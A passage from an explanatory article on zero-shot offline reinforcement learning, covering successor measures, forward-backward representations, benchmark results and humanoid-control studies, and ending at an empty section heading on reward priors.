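# Zero-shot reinforcement learning from offline data: how far task-conditioned policies generalise to unseen rewards

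## What it means to act well on an unseen reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number, the reward, that measures how useful the step was. Over many steps it learns to choose the actions that bring the most reward in the long run. The behaviour it learns normally fits only one reward. A robot that has learned to walk forwards must train again to walk backwards, even though only the reward has changed.

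Zero-shot reinforcement learning aims to avoid retraining an agent for each new reward. The agent first learns from recorded experience that contains no rewards. It is then given a reward function and must act well at once. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) describes the goal as an agent that can solve any task in its environment "instantly with no additional planning or learning". Researchers disagree about how far this is possible. Some hold that one learned summary of the environment can serve every reward, while others attribute any success to the rewards on which the agent practised. There is also a mathematical argument that no finite summary can serve every reward. To assess these views, we first need to define what the agent knows, what it may do with a new reward, and what counts as acting well.

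### States, actions and values

A state is a full description of the agent's situation at one moment. For a simulated walking robot, it lists the positions and velocities of the joints. An action is what the agent does next, such as applying forces at those joints. The environment then moves to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and in this field "a task" means a reward function.

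A reward that arrives t steps later is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount γ is a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The return is the sum of these discounted rewards. With a discount of 0.9, for example, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. (Benchmark scores use "return" for the undiscounted sum of rewards over one episode.) The Q-value of an action in a state, under a given policy, is the expected return from taking that action and then following the policy. The best Q-value is the highest that any policy can achieve. An agent that knows the best Q-values for a task can solve it by taking the action with the highest one in each state.

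In the offline setting, the agent learns from a fixed dataset of transitions without interacting with the environment. Each transition consists of a state, the action taken there, and the state that followed. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, gives the practical reason: trial and error could harm a patient, damage industrial plant or endanger road users. The controller that gathered the data was usually pursuing some other aim, so copying it is not enough. The agent has to combine parts of different recorded paths into one that the dataset does not contain. Ordinary offline learning has a reward for every transition, but with reward-free data the agent must learn something that will be useful for a reward it does not yet know.

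### Why a Q-value is a visit count times a reward

That something is a record of where each way of behaving leads. Suppose the agent starts in state s, takes action a and then follows policy π. Its Q-value is the expected sum, over all later steps t, of γ^t times the reward of the state it then enters. Now group the terms by state instead of by step. Every time the agent enters some state s′ it collects the same reward r(s′), so the terms for s′ add up to r(s′) times the discounted number of visits to s′. Writing M(s, a, s′) for that expected number of visits under policy π gives

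Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) · r(s′), with the sum running over all states s′.

M is the successor measure of the policy. It depends on the environment and the policy but not on the reward. When the state space is continuous, M gives the discounted number of visits to each region, and an integral replaces the sum.

The agent can learn M from transitions alone, because visits can be counted recursively. The visits that follow an action are one visit to the next state, plus the discount factor (say, 0.9) times the visits that follow from there. Each recorded transition provides one sample of the first term, and the agent's current estimate of M provides the second.

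A toy example with three states shows the arithmetic. From s0 the agent can stay, move to s1 or move to s2. Once it enters s1 or s2, it remains there forever. The discount is 0.9, and the rewards for entering s0, s1 and s2 are 0, 1 and 2. Moving to s1 earns 1 at every step, for a return of 10, and moving to s2 earns 2 at every step, for a return of 20. Staying earns nothing now, but the agent can still move to s2 at the next step, so the best return after staying is 0.9 × 20 = 18. The optimal Q-values at s0 are 18 for staying, 10 for moving to s1 and 20 for moving to s2, so the agent should move to s2.

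Calculating from the visits gives the same numbers. The table lists the visits for each course of action, followed by the value of that course under the original rewards and under two other sets of rewards.

| Course of action from s0 | Discounted visits to s0, s1, s2 | Value if rewards are 0, 1, 2 | Value if rewards are 0, 3, 2 | Value if rewards are 1, 0, −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay for ever | 10, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
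| Stay once, then move to s1 | 1, 9, 0 | 9 | 27 | 1 |
| Stay once, then move to s2 | 1, 0, 9 | 18 | 18 | −8 |
| Move to s1 at once | 0, 10, 0 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Move to s2 at once | 0, 0, 10 | 20 | 20 | −10 |

By the recursion, the third row is one visit to s0 plus 0.9 times the ten visits to s2 that follow. Changing the rewards to 0, 3 and 2 doesn't change the visits, so each row's new Q-value takes only three multiplications and a sum. The best Q-values become 27, 30 and 20, and an agent in s0 should now move to s1. With rewards of 1, 0 and −1, they become 10, 0 and −10, and the agent should stay in s0.

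Here, counting starts with the next state, as in Touati and colleagues, while *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) starts with the present one. Starting with the present state would change the first set of Q-values to 16.2, 9 and 18 but would not change the ranking of the actions.

### From one policy to a family of policies

Visits carry over from one reward to another only for a fixed policy, and much of the later argument depends on this limit. Suppose the agent had stored only the visits of the policy that always heads for s2. Under the rewards 1, 0 and −1, that policy's Q-values are −8 for staying, 0 for s1 and −10 for s2. An agent that chose the action with the highest Q-value would move to s1 and earn nothing, although staying for ever is worth 10. The stored visits are correct for the policy that produced them, but they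 mislead the agent here because they assume that after staying once it will move to s2.

One could store the visits of every policy and search them for the best, as the table does. Touati and colleagues similarly note that zero-shot learning is easy if one ignores practicality, since one can list all possible rewards up to some precision and learn the best policy for each in advance. These lists quickly become too long to be practical. For example, Di Ventura and colleagues include among their test problems a small grid of four rooms with 104 states and 4 actions, which has 4^104, or about 4 × 10^62, policies that assign one action to each state.

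The history of the field is largely a history of shortening the list. Jeen traces it to Peter Dayan, who in 1993 defined the table of discounted visits for problems with finitely many states and called it the successor representation. In 2017 André Barreto and colleagues carried the idea over to continuous states by counting features instead of visits. Features are a map φ from a state to a list of d numbers. Touati and colleagues use 50 of them in most of their experiments. The successor features ψ of a policy are the discounted sum of the features it can expect to meet, which is the same as its visits multiplied by φ. If a reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights z, then the Q-value is the same weighted sum of the successor features:

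if r(s) = φ(s) · z, then Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · z.

In the toy case, let one feature equal 1 in s1 and 0 elsewhere, and let a second equal 1 in s2 and 0 elsewhere. An agent that stays once and then moves to s2 has successor features of 0 and 9, and the weights 1 and 2 recover the value of 18. No weights can produce the rewards 1, 0 and −1, because every weighted sum of these two features gives s0 a reward of 0. The rewards that are exact weighted sums of the features make up their span. With one feature per state, the span contains every reward, and the successor features are the same as the visits. Di Ventura and colleagues note that a single feature is enough for any single reward if that feature is the reward itself, but an agent that must choose its features before it learns the reward cannot use this.

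Barreto and colleagues also proposed a way to combine several stored policies. For a new reward, the agent computes each stored policy's Q-values and takes the action with the highest value across all of them. The resulting policy is at least as good as the best stored policy. It can still be much worse than the optimal policy for the new reward if no stored policy resembles the optimal one. The search also takes longer with each policy added.

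In 2018, Diana Borsa and colleagues removed the search by indexing policies by the rewards they are best for. The weights z, now called the task vector, become an input to the agent. One network estimates the successor features ψ(s, a, z) of the policy for task z, and that policy picks the action with the highest ψ(s, a, z) · z. The successor features and the policy are defined in terms of each other, so training has to make them consistent for all task vectors at once. When actions are continuous, the agent can't check them all, so a second network learns to propose the best one. The result is a task-conditioned policy, a single policy that takes the state and a task vector and acts for the task the vector represents. The forward-backward representation, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced in 2021, applies the same technique to the successor measure itself.

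Training such a policy does involve rewards. The usual method, described by Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, is to draw a task vector z at random, treat φ(s) · z as the reward, improve the policy for that reward, and repeat with other vectors. Di Ventura and colleagues call this "pseudo reward-free" training. The sampled rewards carry no information about the tasks the policy will face later, and whether training on them prepares it for those tasks is an empirical question.

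### What "zero-shot" permits and forbids

Here, "unseen" means that only the reward changes between training and testing. The states, the actions, the way the environment responds and the discount all stay the same. Jeen illustrates the limit with a smart thermostat. A thermostat that trains with a target of 22°C and then has to hold 18°C in the same building faces an unseen reward. Moving it from a house to an office block with the same target is a different problem, because the physics has changed. Zero-shot ability may also cover only some kinds of reward. An agent that can reach any place on demand has it for goals, but may have no way to take in a reward for running fast.

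The new reward can arrive in two forms. Sometimes it is an explicit rule, such as 1 at a known goal and 0 everywhere else. More often it is a batch of stored states labelled with their rewards, from which the agent computes a task vector, usually by least squares. Touati and colleagues acknowledge that only the first form is truly zero-shot and call the second "few-shot, zero-planning". For each test task, Bendib and colleagues reveal the rewards of 5,120 random states from a dataset of ten million transitions. Touati and colleagues used 10,000 states. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) used 50,000 on its hardest benchmark. (A behavioural foundation model is a pretrained agent that returns a policy for any reward it receives.) In a simulator, a few lines of code can compute these labels, but labelling thousands of states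 by hand would take enough work that "zero-shot" might seem a generous name. Still, the agent takes no steps in the environment to obtain the labels, and it doesn't find out how well its policy works before the test begins.

A zero-shot agent cannot train further or plan at test time, where planning means reasoning through possible sequences of states to construct a new course of action. Di Ventura and colleagues treat the two together because both produce policies that the agent had not already encoded. Further training does this with extra data, and planning does it with a separate model of the environment. An agent that has learned to predict the next state perfectly therefore does not qualify if it must plan anew for every reward. ReLA and LoLA, two adaptation methods that Tu and colleagues use for comparison, do not qualify either, because each uses 20 episodes per task in the environment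 to collect rewards.

The usual definition also rules out "substantial computation", which is vague. Di Ventura and colleagues propose a more precise criterion, instant extraction, which requires that the computation needed to produce a policy not grow with the number of behaviours the agent has encoded. A task-conditioned policy meets it, because the agent computes one vector and feeds it to the network, however many policies the network holds. Barreto's search through stored policies does not, although it only selects among existing behaviours and often finishes quickly. Di Ventura and colleagues don't exclude such methods from zero-shot RL outright. They treat instant extraction as the strict end of a scale and admit that they cannot say where along it a search stops being zero-shot. The criterion also does not limit how long the single computation may take. Tu and colleagues' method still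 meets it, even though it adjusts the task vector over 500 optimisation steps, which takes about a second, while every network stays frozen.

### The test beds and the oracle

Most of the evidence comes from simulated robots, and three benchmarks recur.

The most common benchmark pairs the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies, with ExORL, a collection of datasets that exploration algorithms gathered without a task. Bendib and colleagues use data from one such algorithm, random network distillation, which steers the agent towards states it has rarely met. The dataset holds 10,000 trajectories of 1,000 steps each. The Walker, a two-legged robot that moves in a plane, must stand, walk, run or flip. The Cheetah, also planar, earns reward in proportion to its speed, up to 2 metres per second for the walking tasks and 10 for the running ones, forwards or backwards. The Quadruped, a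 four-legged robot in three dimensions whose state has 78 numbers, must stand, walk, run or jump. Most of these rewards are dense, meaning nearly every state earns something and better states earn more. Researchers often add a maze in which a point must reach given positions. The tasks vary from study to study, which makes averages hard to compare. Touati and colleagues test 13, Bendib and colleagues 12 and Tu and colleagues 20.

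OGBench, a benchmark designed for goal-reaching, poses the opposite difficulty. Tu and colleagues use nine of its domains, with five test tasks in each. In five of the domains the agent must navigate a maze, and in the other four it must manipulate objects such as cubes and puzzles. The rewards are sparse, so only the few states in which the task is complete have a different reward from the rest. The score is the percentage of attempts that succeed. The agent observes either the robot's own measurements or camera images.

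HumEnv is a benchmark for controlling a simulated humanoid. Tu and colleagues test 45 tasks with dense rewards, such as crawling and raising the arms, and report the return as a fraction of an expert's. They also test 50 target poses that the body must reach and hold. The benchmark has no explicit reward for the poses, so they use closeness to the target instead.

A raw score on these tasks is hard to interpret without a reference. The ideal reference is the best possible policy for each reward, but nobody knows that policy for a simulated quadruped. Touati and colleagues therefore judge the zero-shot policy by how close it comes to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieves on the same dataset when every transition is labelled with the true reward. They use TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and report zero-shot scores as a percentage of its score. Bendib and colleagues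 call the same reference the oracle. Unlike the zero-shot agent, the oracle is given the task from the start and trained only on that task.

The oracle's score comes from one algorithm trained on one dataset, so it can fall below the best achievable performance, especially when the data are poor. Offline TD3 scored badly on all the Quadruped tasks when Touati and colleagues trained it on data collected by Proto, an exploration method. A zero-shot agent can reach a high percentage of such a score and still barely walk. For this reason, the researchers also report a version of TD3 trained with unlimited interaction with the environment. A gap between the two versions of TD3 points to the data or the difficulty of learning offline, while a gap between the zero-shot agent and offline TD3 more closely reflects the performance lost by not knowing the reward in advance.

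## The case that one representation can serve every reward

In principle, an agent that learns without rewards can do as well as one that knew its task from the start. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, proved that two learned functions, together called a forward-backward (FB) representation, can hold enough information about an environment to yield the best policy for any reward. To find that policy at test time, the agent only has to compute an average. Most recent work in the field builds on FB, and Touati has since helped apply it to a real humanoid robot.

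### Two functions and a family of policies

In the toy example, the stored visits misled the agent because they belonged to a single policy. FB stores visits for a whole family of policies, one for each task vector z. The forward function F(s, a, z) returns d numbers that summarise where the agent will go if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy for z. The backward function B(s′) returns d numbers that summarise the ways of reaching s′. If π_z is the policy for z and M_z is its successor measure, an exact FB representation satisfies two conditions for every z:

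- **Visit equation:** M_z(s, a, s′) = (F(s, a, z) · B(s′)) × ρ(s′)
- **Greedy rule:** π_z(s) is the action a with the highest F(s, a, z) · z

The factor ρ(s′) is the fraction of states in the dataset that are s′. It lets the agent replace sums over all states, which it can't compute, with averages over states in the dataset. F and π_z depend on each other, since F counts the visits of π_z and π_z uses F to pick its actions.

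The theorem concerns a reward r that arrives after training. Let z_r be the average of r(s)B(s) over the states in the dataset. If the representation is exact, then π_{z_r} is an optimal policy for r, and the best Q-values are F(s, a, z_r) · z_r. This holds for every bounded reward function. The proof takes four steps:

1. Take any task vector z. The Q-value of π_z under r is its visits times the reward, Σ M_z(s, a, s′) r(s′). By the visit equation, this equals Σ (F(s, a, z) · B(s′)) ρ(s′) r(s′).
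2. F does not depend on s′, so it comes out of the sum. What remains inside is Σ ρ(s′) r(s′) B(s′), which is z_r. The Q-value of π_z under r is therefore F(s, a, z) · z_r.
3. Now choose z = z_r. The Q-value of π_{z_r} under r is F(s, a, z_r) · z_r.
4. By the greedy rule, π_{z_r} picks the action with the highest value of exactly this expression, so it always takes the action that its own Q-values rank highest. Such a policy is optimal. If a better policy existed, then in some state a single change of action would already raise the return.

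The toy example with three states shows what F has to learn. Suppose the dataset contains s0, s1 and s2 equally often, and let B(s′) have a 3 in the position for s′ and zeros elsewhere. Then z_r is the list of three rewards, and F(s, a, z_r) is the list of visits to each state when the agent takes action a in s and then follows the best policy for those rewards. For the rewards 0, 1 and 2, the visits for staying in s0 are 1, 0 and 9, because the agent moves to s2 at the next step. The value of staying is 18, as before. For the rewards 1, 0 and −1, the visits are 10, 0 and 0, because the best policy never leaves s0. Staying is now worth 10, whereas the agent with one stored policy valued it at −8.

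The same construction works in any environment with finitely many states and actions. Touati and Ollivier prove that an exact representation exists whenever d is at least the number of states times the number of actions. For their maze of 11 by 11 cells with five actions, a representation of at most 605 numbers is enough. No finite d is exact in a continuous space, and the opposing argument that no finite representation can suffice starts from this limit.

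### Why a short list of numbers might be enough

A few numbers per state can be enough to represent some large sets of tasks. Suppose an agent on a clock face with 12 positions can move one hour forwards, move one hour back or stay. B(s′) is the two coordinates of position s′ on the circle, and F is the coordinates of the position that the agent's next action leads to. The product F · B is then the cosine of the angle between the two positions. For an agent at 12 o'clock that wants to reach 3, moving forwards scores cos 60° = 0.5, staying scores 0 and moving back scores −0.5. Two numbers per state are enough to reach any of the 12 positions, and would be enough on a ring of 12,000. On an n-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around, Touati and Ollivier need 2n numbers. These solutions cover only rewards for reaching a single place, and Touati and Ollivier could not show that their training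 method finds them.

Touati and colleagues give a more general argument for compressing the successor measure rather than the one-step transitions. They consider an agent that wanders at random around a ring of n positions. Any function on the ring is a sum of waves, and wave k completes k cycles around it. One random step multiplies wave k by cos(2πk/n). A quarter of these factors lie between about 0.71 and 1, and those of the smoothest waves are almost equal, so they give little basis for choosing which waves to keep. When the discount is close to 1, summing over all future steps turns the factor into roughly n²/(2π²k²). The tenth wave then counts for a hundredth as much as the first, and a few smooth waves describe most of the agent's future visits.

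The representation loses fine detail. With d = 25 in the small maze, the agent often stopped right next to its goal because the representation blurred neighbouring cells together.

Suppose that F · B differs from the true visits, each divided by ρ, by at most ε on average over the dataset, for every starting state and action. Touati and Ollivier prove that the policy's return then falls short of the optimum by at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward. This bound shrinks to zero as training reduces ε, but it is loose. With a discount of 0.98, the visits from any starting point add up to 50. An average error of 0.5, or 1 per cent of that total, gives a bound of 75 times the largest reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 50, so this bound is uninformative.

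Under a finer version of the bound, only errors at states and actions one step away from the optimal path matter for a given reward. That path is unknown until the reward is specified, so training still has to reduce the error everywhere.

### How the agent learns F, B and the policy

In practice F, B and the policy are neural networks. Most of the experiments by Touati and colleagues used five million recorded transitions and a million training updates. Each update has five steps:

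1. **Sample a task vector.** The agent draws a z for each transition in the batch. Half of these vectors are random points on a sphere, and the other half stand for reaching a random recorded state. (The effect of this choice is a research question of its own.)
2. **Sample transitions.** The agent draws 1,024 transitions, each made up of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. It also draws unrelated states s⁺ from the same dataset.
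3. **Apply the Bellman loss.** The policy supplies its action a′ for s′ and z. The agent then adjusts F and B to reduce the average of

   [F(s, a, z) · B(s⁺) − γ F(s′, a′, z) · B(s⁺)]² − 2 F(s, a, z) · B(s′).

4. **Improve the policy.** The agent adjusts the policy so that the action it picks in s has a higher value of F(s, a, z) · z.
5. **Keep B orthonormal.** The agent adjusts B so that, over the dataset, each of its d components has an average square of 1 and the product of any two different components averages 0.

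The loss in step 3 comes from the recursion for visits, which counts one visit to s⁺ if s⁺ is the next state. In a continuous space, a randomly drawn s⁺ almost never coincides with the next state, so comparing the two sides of the recursion directly would miss that visit. Squaring the difference and averaging over all s⁺ solves the problem, because the visit then enters only through the product F(s, a, z) · B(s′) at the state s′ that the agent reached. This product gives the last term of the loss. Since every transition reaches some state, each one provides a training signal, even without a reward. The part of the squared term that follows γ uses slowly updated copies of F and B, a standard way to keep such training stable.

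Step 5 is necessary because the loss depends only on the product of F and B, which stays the same if, for example, F is doubled and B is halved. Orthonormality fixes the scale and prevents the components of B from duplicating each other.

Given a reward, the agent averages r(s)B(s) over the labelled states to obtain z_r. If the task is to reach a known state g, the agent can skip the labels and set z = B(g).

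The theorem describes a solution but does not guarantee that this loop will find it. All three networks change at once, and each one's target depends on the others. Touati and Ollivier also note that the true error can't be observed during training. The training loss therefore doesn't show how close F · B is to the real visits, and a researcher has to test the policies.

### The same method with separate features

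Universal successor features, the method that Borsa and colleagues introduced in 2018, use almost the same loop. The difference is that the features φ come from a separate learning method, such as one that compresses and reconstructs states. The agent then trains ψ to reduce

[ψ(s, a, z) · z − φ(s′) · z − γ ψ(s′, a′, z) · z]².

This is ordinary Q-learning for the reward φ(s) · z. Task vectors and transitions are sampled the same way as in FB, and ψ replaces F in the policy update. Jeen describes the two as functionally equivalent for this purpose. For a reward in the span of φ, least squares recovers the weights, and the policy for those weights is optimal. The proof is the same as for FB, because ψ(s, a, z) · z is then the policy's Q-value.

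Touati and colleagues show that when B is orthonormal, an exact F is the successor features of B. Bendib and colleagues accordingly treat FB as an extension of successor features that avoids learning the state features explicitly. FB's practical advantage is that a single loss trains both F and B. Successor features require a separate choice of how to learn φ, and a poor choice can ruin the result. The loss for ψ alone is not enough to learn φ, because it is zero whenever φ and ψ are zero everywhere. Setting F and B to zero does not satisfy the visit equation, because the agent always visits some state.

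With a finite d, FB guarantees optimal policies only for rewards in the span of B. This mostly removes its apparent advantage over successor features, which cover only the span of φ rather than every reward. FB still has the advantage that raising d can enlarge its span, with no new features to design.

### The first experiments, 2021

Touati and Ollivier tested FB in four environments: the 11-by-11 maze, a continuous maze with slightly random movement, a simulated robot arm called FetchReach, and the video game Ms. Pacman, which the agent saw as screen images. The main task was to reach an arbitrary goal, such as one of 148 positions on the Ms. Pacman screen. For comparison, they trained DQN, a standard algorithm for discrete actions, with the goal as an extra input. DQN learned nothing in Ms. Pacman until they added hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed attempt as a successful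 attempt to reach wherever the agent ended up.

The forward-backward (FB) representation improved as its dimension d grew, and at the best setting of d it matched the goal-reaching baseline in every environment. In Ms. Pacman, FB learned faster than the baseline, and about 100 dimensions were enough despite the enormous number of possible screens.

The more interesting tests used rewards that an agent trained only on single goals can't accept. To reach one place while avoiding another, the agent subtracted a multiple of the forbidden place's B vector from the goal's B vector. To reach the nearer of two goals, it added their B vectors. The second task tests the theory because the best Q-values for the pair of goals are not the sum of the Q-values for each, so an agent that merely added its single-goal Q-values would not solve it. The FB agent followed sensible paths in both cases, though the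 evidence is example trajectories rather than success rates.

FB also had two advantages in these experiments. The agents gathered new data during training instead of learning from a fixed dataset, and in FetchReach and Ms. Pacman they did so by following the policies they were learning. In Ms. Pacman, B received only the character's position on the screen, which restricted the possible rewards to functions of two coordinates. This is a much smaller problem than handling any reward on the full screen.

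### The offline benchmark, 2022

The second study removed the first of these advantages. Touati and colleagues trained FB and ten versions of successor features on three fixed datasets, each collected by a different exploration algorithm: random network distillation (RND), APS or Proto. They tested each method on the 13 Walker, Cheetah, Quadruped and maze tasks and repeated every experiment with ten random seeds. To avoid fitting each method to the tests, they tuned the hyperparameters by hand on the Walker with RND data and reused them elsewhere, with some changes for the maze.

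Overall, FB averaged 81 per cent of the score of offline TD3, the oracle for each dataset. On the RND data it reached 85 per cent. The next best method, a version of successor features, averaged 74 per cent.

The average hides large differences. The table gives FB's scores on some of the tasks, on a scale that runs up to 1,000.

| Task | APS data | Proto data | RND data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, walk | 844 | 908 | 827 |
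| Cheetah, run | 267 | 210 | 247 |
| Walker, walk | 817 | 917 | 760 |
| Walker, run | 346 | 336 | 388 |
| Quadruped, stand | 924 | 287 | 815 |
| Maze, reach a goal | 410 | 326 | 710 |

FB scored well on walking and poorly on running with every dataset. The low running scores are not by themselves evidence against FB, because the data may not contain fast running for any method to learn from. The same applies to FB's failure on the Quadruped with the Proto data, where offline TD3 also failed.

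Successor features built on an untrained random network beat FB on all four Quadruped tasks with the RND data, scoring 919 against 815 for standing and 586 against 528 for walking. High Quadruped scores are therefore weak evidence that a learned representation is good. The maze is a much better test, because random features scored 9 there and FB scored 710.

These results showed that one trained agent per environment could handle all of that environment's test tasks, and that it performed only modestly worse than agents trained separately on each. That was a real advance in 2022, when FB had been tested only on goals in a few environments. But the results are limited evidence for the claim about every reward, because 13 tasks in four environments are a small and unusually favourable sample of all possible rewards. Rewards for walking, running and standing depend on a few quantities, such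 as speed and height, and change smoothly from state to state. A compressed representation should handle rewards like these best. All the environments were also deterministic.

Later tests have both supported and narrowed the result. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing arbitrary rewards, using a 9-by-9 grid in which every cell has its own random reward and the agent must find the best cell and stay there. They took the better of FB and a newer method of the same family, trained it on data from random movement, and let it infer each reward over six episodes. In a single fixed grid, the agent adapted to new rewards, and its performance held up as the number of rewards grew. This is good evidence for the central claim, though the grid had only 81 cells. The agent failed when they trained it on several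 grid layouts at once.

Other work addresses the quality of the data. In step 3 of the training loop, the policy may choose an action a′ that the dataset does not contain for that state, so nothing corrects an inflated estimate of its value. To prevent this, ordinary offline methods constrain the policy or the value estimates. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023) extended such constraints from a single policy to the infinite family of policies that a zero-shot agent learns.

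### Humanoids, with help from simulation and human motion

The most impressive demonstrations of FB involve humanoid bodies, but they do not come from offline training. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) controlled a simulated humanoid with a 358-dimensional state and 69-dimensional actions. They argue that plain FB struggles with such a body because random exploration rarely produces useful behaviour, and because nothing in particular directs the representation's limited capacity towards the behaviours people want. When the data are poor, FB tends to collapse into a few policies that do badly on the tasks of interest.

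Their method, FB-CPR, adds live practice and motion-capture recordings. The agent trains in the simulator for 30 million steps, repeatedly drawing a task vector, acting on it and storing the result. The 8,902 recordings show about 29 hours of people walking, dancing and doing housework. They contain body positions but no actions or rewards.

The agent turns each recording into a task vector by averaging B over its states. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish recorded pairs of state and task vector from pairs that the agent's own policies produce. The policy then maximises F(s, a, z) · z plus a bonus for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as human. The recordings therefore focus training on human-like behaviours within an enormous space of possible ones.

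The researchers tested the agent on the 45 rewards and 50 poses of HumEnv, and on 990 recordings it had not seen. In the table, the reference for rewards and poses is TD3, trained from scratch on each task with access to the simulator. The reference for imitation is PHC, a motion-tracking algorithm trained separately on each recording. The larger model has 288 million parameters instead of 25 million.

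| Test | FB-CPR | Larger FB-CPR | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return on 45 rewards | 152 | 180 | 250 |
| Poses reached | 48% | 66% | 98% |
| Unseen motions tracked to the end | 83% | 84% | 94% |

On reward-based tasks, the smaller model achieved 61 per cent of TD3's performance and the larger one 72 per cent. The smaller model took about 12 seconds to label the states, compute the task vector and run an episode. A planning method with access to the true simulator scored 18 per cent higher but took at least 30 minutes per episode.

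The returns may understate how well FB-CPR did. Fifty people compared clips of it with clips of TD3 and judged that the two solved the reward tasks about equally often, but they found FB-CPR more human-like in 83 per cent of cases. TD3 had often found strange movements that satisfied the reward formula. FB-CPR's more human-like movement comes from the motion recordings, not from the ability of F and B to represent rewards. But F and B also seem to contribute, because performance on both rewards and imitation fell when the researchers removed F(s, a, z) · z from the policy's objective and left only the human-likeness bonus.

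Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, applied the method to a real robot, the Unitree G1, which has 29 controllable joints. They again trained in simulation, this time with 40 long motion recordings. To prepare the policy for the real world, they randomly varied the robot's mass, friction and sensor noise during training. They also penalised unsafe movements, such as pushing a joint to its limit. The policy received only what the robot's sensors could measure, while F and B received the full simulated state.

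These changes reduced performance. In simulation, the version for the real robot averaged a return of 222 on the reward tasks, compared with 299 for an idealised version with full information and no random variation. This 26 per cent loss was much larger than the losses for imitating motions (2 per cent) and reaching poses (11 per cent). Li and colleagues attributed it partly to their use of sparse rewards, which leave little room for error. They also found that, for the same reward, computing the task vector from a different random sample of states sometimes gave a very poor policy.

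One network controlled the physical robot as it followed dances, moved between poses, walked at a requested velocity, raised its arms and sat down. Adding the rewards for walking backwards and raising its arms made the robot do both at once. It also stayed upright when kicked and got up after being dragged to the ground. The researchers describe these trials and include pictures but give no success rates for the reward tasks, so the trials establish that the method can work on hardware but not how reliably.

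Both humanoid projects therefore support a narrower claim than the original, that a single policy with a task vector can produce a wide range of useful behaviour for a complex body on request. It is much less clear that reward-free offline data are enough to train such a policy. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their robot's abilities depend on the motions in its training data, and Tirinzoni and colleagues report that FB-CPR struggles with movements on the ground, which are unlike most of its recordings. Plain FB does far worse on such movements, with scores between 4 and 33 per cent of FB-CPR's on eight crawling tasks in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026).

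Tirinzoni and colleagues also tested offline training directly. They trained an offline version of FB, with a correction for overestimated values, on all 30 million transitions that an FB-CPR agent had gathered, using the same number of updates. The offline agent performed substantially worse than FB-CPR, even though the data must have covered the useful behaviours, since a capable agent had produced it while learning. Part of the reason may be that the offline agent could not try out its own policies and correct its mistakes. But it also trained without the discriminator, which uses human motion to guide FB-CPR, so the experiment does not show how much of the gap came from learning offline and how much from losing that guidance.

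## The case that generalisation comes from the training rewards

The motion recordings helped FB-CPR by focusing its training on behaviour that people want. A second view of zero-shot learning holds that an agent does well on an unseen reward if that reward resembles those it trained on, so the researcher's main job is to design the distribution of training rewards. Statisticians call such a distribution a prior because it represents what the researcher expects before seeing the real tasks.

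FB and successor features train policies only on rewards that are weighted sums of their features, so the researcher can influence the training rewards only through the features and the rule for sampling task vectors. A researcher who specifies the prior over rewards directly can include any computable reward.

The prior over training rewards can't make all reward functions equally likely. If the reward in each state were an independent random number, labels for a few thousand states couldn't be used to predict the rest, and no short code could describe the task. A useful prior needs some structure, but it should not build in too many assumptions about the test tasks.

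### Functional reward encoding

Frans, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*, built an agent around this idea. Their method, FRE, first learns to compress rewards into short codes and then trains a policy that takes a code as input. It has five steps:

1. **Draw a reward.** The reward comes from one of three families with equal probability. A goal-reaching reward is −1 at every step until the agent reaches a chosen recorded state. A linear reward is a weighted sum of the numbers that describe the state, with random weights, most of them zero. A neural-network reward is the output of a small network with random weights.
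2. **Label two sets of states.** The agent computes the reward in 32 random states from the dataset, and then in 8 others.
3. **Encode the first set.** A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, reads the 32 pairs of state and reward as an unordered set. It outputs a mean and a spread for each number in the code z, and the agent samples z from that distribution.
4. **Predict the second set.** A second network, the decoder, receives z and one of the 8 other states, and predicts the reward there. Training adjusts both networks to reduce

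   (average squared error of the predictions) + β × KL(distribution of z given the 32 pairs ‖ standard normal distribution).

5. **Freeze the encoder and train the policy.** The agent draws new rewards, encodes each one, and learns to maximise it with z as an input.

The KL term in step 4 penalises the distribution of z for departing from a fixed bell curve. The distribution has to differ between rewards for z to carry any information about the task, so the penalty limits how much information z can hold. The encoder therefore keeps only details that help to predict the reward in other states. This trade-off is known as an information bottleneck. Frans and colleagues set β, the weight on the penalty, to 0.01, which is mild.

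Step 5 uses implicit Q-learning (IQL), a standard offline algorithm. IQL estimates the value of a state with a loss that penalises underestimates more than overestimates, which pushes the estimate towards the value of the best recorded action. It never evaluates actions missing from the data, so it avoids the inflated estimates that can cause errors in FB. The encoder stays frozen so that each z keeps the same meaning while IQL learns its Q-values.

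At test time, FRE's encoder converts 32 reward-labelled states into a code, and the policy can act on it immediately. FB averages r(s)B(s) over states, so doubling a reward doubles its task vector. FRE's code doesn't have to scale with the reward in this way, and the rewards it represents need not be weighted sums of any features.

### How far the training rewards explain the results

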